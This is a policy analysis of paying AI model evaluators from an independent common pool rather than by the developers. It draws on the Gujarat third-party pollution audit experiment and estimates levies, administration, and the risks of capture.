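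## Paying reviewers from a common pool: the Gujarat audit experiment and its AI counterparts

HEI's sponsors cannot choose the researchers they pay for. A common pool would apply the same rule to companies whose own products are under review, because an independent administrator would appoint the reviewers. Nobody has run such a pool for pre-release reviews of AI models. The best evidence on whether one would make reports more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a pool on 473 industrial plants there.

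### Why "auditee pays" produces lenient reports

In most industries the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer, an arrangement called "auditee pays". The company can drop a strict reviewer and hire another, so it can get a lenient report without asking for a false one. Suppose an evaluator reports a serious flaw in a developer's model, and the developer hires a competing evaluator for its next three reviews. Other evaluators will notice, and those that need the income will have a reason to become known for leniency.

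Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Investors then relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

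The standard example in financial auditing is Enron, an energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. According to Tech Policy Press, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Congress responded by creating a board, funded by a compulsory fee on companies, to supervise auditors. But companies still choose and pay their auditors.

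AI policy in the United States is following the same pattern. The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require yearly audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. The bill would bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose the auditor and could pay it.

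### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, but each plant still hired and paid its own auditor.

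By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included every plant in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this type of audit. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

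1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

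#### False reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles from their boilers, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Many auditors seem to have made up plausible figures just under the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the reformed system they did so for about 5%, a reduction of roughly 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement was not due to the pool attracting more honest auditors.

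About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

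The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, the share was under 10%. In a separate part of the project, the regulator's inspections rose from two to four a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, an earlier report to one of the study's funders, that inspectors cited more violations but the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution. They suggested that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. An AI pool could similarly produce accurate reports that change little if nobody acts on them.

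#### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, the pool and the back-checks together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. A higher fee without back-checks would let auditors pocket the extra money and keep inventing figures. Random assignment would do little if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

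The researchers could say more about accuracy pay because they added it a year later. Pollution readings in the reformed group's audits jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began, with no similar jump in the other group. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign it to auditors at random. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks worked independently. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system when they had recently had a back-check at one of those plants.

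#### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks four years later, and officials were checking audit reports themselves. The brief suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or pressure from existing auditors, may explain this. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. Neither had a system of outside auditors or a court order requiring one.

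India's 2025 national audit rules include random assignment and a ban on financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out, and they leave fees to later government guidelines. Governments have thus been more willing to adopt random assignment than the rest of the package, and the 80% figure applies only to the full package.

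#### Back-checks for AI models

An AI pool could copy the back-checks by having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. This would work well for fixed lists of questions, where two careful teams should get similar scores. It would work less well for attempts to break a model's safeguards, because success depends heavily on skill, and a team that broke them would not be wrong just because the other team failed.

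Paying evaluators to agree with the second team could therefore punish the best ones. It would be better to check whether the second team can reproduce each flaw the evaluator reported, and whether it finds serious flaws the evaluator missed. An evaluator would lose pay for inventing a flaw or overlooking an obvious one, but not for finding one that nobody else had found.

### Proposals for an AI pool

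In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press. The leading developers would supply most of the money, and donors could add to it. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to start assessing a different company after a set period, and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

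Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pool in which a committee would choose evaluators from competing bids rather than assign them at random. The committee would judge bidders on expertise, security and conflicts of interest, and compare prices only among those that qualify. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Selection by committee would probably match evaluators to models better than a lottery, but it would also give the committee discretion that developers could try to influence. The proposal sets aside a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

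Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work. An industry body or independent organisation could collect a levy from every developer, or a regulator could run the pool. Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, such as hospitals or banks, could also pay for reviews of the models they rely on. These businesses would want to know about faults, but each might wait for another to pay.

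The paper describes regulators and insurers as particularly promising. A developer could look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay the claims if a reviewer missed a danger. But insurers' incentive to hire strict reviewers is weakest for the worst disasters. If a policy covers losses up to $500 million, the insurer has no extra reason to distinguish a model that could cause $1 billion of damage from one that could cause $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie also note that insurers find global risks harder to handle than local ones such as car accidents, and say that strong liability laws are necessary for insurance to work.

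#### The AI Safety Fund

Developers already have a joint fund, but it pays for research, including work on new tests, and not for reviews of their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, along with donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund began in October 2023 with just over $10 million.

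The Meridian Institute initially ran the fund as an independent administrator, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which represents the developers, took over. That December, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of grants totaling over $5 million, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow research projects.

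| | AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Reviews of developers' models | Research, including new tests |
| Source of money | Developers' contributions, linked to their spending, plus donations | Contributions from developers and donors |
| Administrator | Independent non-profit | Independent non-profit until 2025, then the developers' own body |
| Future income | Grows with the industry's spending | No regular income announced |

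The change of administrator matters because the recipients include Apollo Research and SecureBio, which also evaluate developers' models. An organisation that represents the developers now controls a fund that supports some of their reviewers. There is no sign that the Forum has used this to reward leniency, and the research is useful. But the fund had an independent administrator for less than two years, and a pool that paid for reviews would need a plan for replacing an administrator that closed.

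### A levy that would pay for 18 reviews a year

The programme of 18 reviews a year estimated earlier would cost $26 million to $44 million, depending on salaries. A pool would have further costs. This example adds a second team to repeat a fifth of the work, 10% for administration, and a reserve that would reach about six months' spending after three years.

| Item | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
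|---|---|---|
| 18 reviews | $26 million | $44 million |
| Back-checks on a fifth of the work | $5 million | $9 million |
| Administration | $3 million | $5 million |
| Payments into the reserve | $6 million | $10 million |
| Total per year | $40 million | $68 million |

The strictest part of the FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and spend heavily on AI. If six developers only just reached that revenue, together they would earn about $10 billion a year. A levy of 0.4% would cover the lower estimate, and a levy of 0.68% would cover the higher one.

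The rate would be much lower if the companies were larger. Suppose one developer earns $50 billion a year, another $30 billion and four others $5 billion each, for a total of $100 billion. A levy of 0.04% would raise $40 million. The largest developer would pay $20 million, the next $12 million and the others $2 million each.

If all six companies' revenue then fell by 30%, the levy would raise $28 million. The pool would need $34 million a year once its reserve was full, so an $18 million reserve would cover the gap for three years. Losing the largest developer would cut income to $20 million, and the reserve would then last about 15 months. In a voluntary pool, that developer could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a report.

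The law would also have to define revenue. A levy on all of Google's revenue would fall heavily on its advertising business, while a levy on AI revenue alone would encourage companies to label AI income as something else. Capital spending may be easier to measure, but a developer that rents computers instead of buying them would pay too little. If six companies each paid the $10 million to $50 million that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, they would raise $60 million to $300 million, which would cover even the higher estimate in most cases.

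### How a pool can fail

#### Capture of the administrator

A developer that cannot choose its evaluator may try to influence whoever does. It could press for industry members on the administrator's board, or persuade the administrator that only evaluators who have worked with its systems are qualified. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude both developers and evaluators from governing the administrator, since established evaluators also have an interest in keeping out new ones. A public body would approve the budget, and an outside firm would audit the accounts every year.

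Funding a reviewer in advance makes it more independent, but only until the money runs out. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years of funding for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board needs Meta to keep adding to the trust. A compulsory levy would avoid this dependence, although a pool run by a government agency would be exposed to political pressure like that on the US government's testing centre.

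#### Too few evaluators

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that at the start of 2026, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many evaluators also specialise in one kind of danger. If only two groups can test for biological weapons risks and one has a conflict of interest, the developer will know in advance which group will do the review. It could then try to win over that group with research contracts or job offers.

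METR might also refuse the work, since its policy is not to accept money from AI companies. It would have to decide whether a compulsory levy counts as company money when the companies have no say in how it is spent.

The administrator could draw individual testers at random and combine people from several organisations into one team. It could also assign evaluators for two or three models at a time, because learning a developer's systems takes weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for a similar reason. Longer assignments would make back-checks more important, since evaluators would have more time to become friendly with the developer.

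A government could do the reviews itself until more private verifiers exist. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends starting this way because it finds no healthy market of private verifiers today. Once there were enough, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If the chosen verifiers kept giving better marks than the assigned ones, the regulator would have direct evidence of leniency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five leading developers, government reviews could be faster and more independent than reviews by a new private industry. They would be more independent of the developers, but not necessarily of politics, as the Trump administration's treatment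 of its own testing centre shows.

#### Companies that refuse to join

A safe developer may join a voluntary pool to prove itself, while a careless one stays out. One solution is to reward developers for joining. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers certified by an authorised private body should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could attract many developers, but it would also make a lenient certificate very valuable. If developers could choose among certifiers, they could shop for the most lenient one, as issuers have done with credit rating agencies. The legal protection would also give insurers less reason to look for dangers, because they would have fewer claims to pay.

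Compulsory membership is simpler. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and they do not choose the reviewer. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded body under federal oversight, in which independent experts would review models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that he compared it to FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms under authority from a government agency. The administration was considering a similar body but had not said how it would fund one.

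A law that only required developers to pay for reviews would still let them control reviewers' access. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the requirement applied to them.

### Starting a pool with charitable or public money

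Money raised for the experiment initially funded Gujarat's pool. The study's funders included the US National Science Foundation and 3ie, a non-profit whose donors include the British government and the Gates and Hewlett foundations. Plants began paying the fixed fees only after the regulator saw the results and adopted the reform. Donors could likewise pay for an AI trial that developers would be reluctant to fund and legislators reluctant to impose without evidence.

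For example, a trial could cover 18 models and the five types of risk in ARI's blueprint, making 90 assessments a year. A lottery would assign half to evaluators appointed by the pool and half to evaluators whom the developers choose and pay. At the lower estimate, donors would pay about $13 million a year for the pool's half and $5 million for back-checks on both halves. Back-checking a fifth of the assessments would give only 18 comparisons a year, so the trial would have to run for several years or repeat more of the tests. It could never be as conclusive as the Gujarat study of 473 plants, because the same few developers would appear repeatedly.

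Donors should give the administrator the whole sum at the start and not help appoint evaluators. Their ties to AI companies would still matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no money generated by an AI company should influence the standards for safety and testing, and that industry should pay for shared testing tools instead. That rule would exclude gifts from Anthropic's founders but allow government grants.

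A pool would also need enough donations to operate until a levy replaced them. In Gujarat, the statewide reform came four years after the experiment ended. At $34 million a year, running an AI pool for that long would cost about $136 million, less than Coefficient Giving has promised to Resolution.
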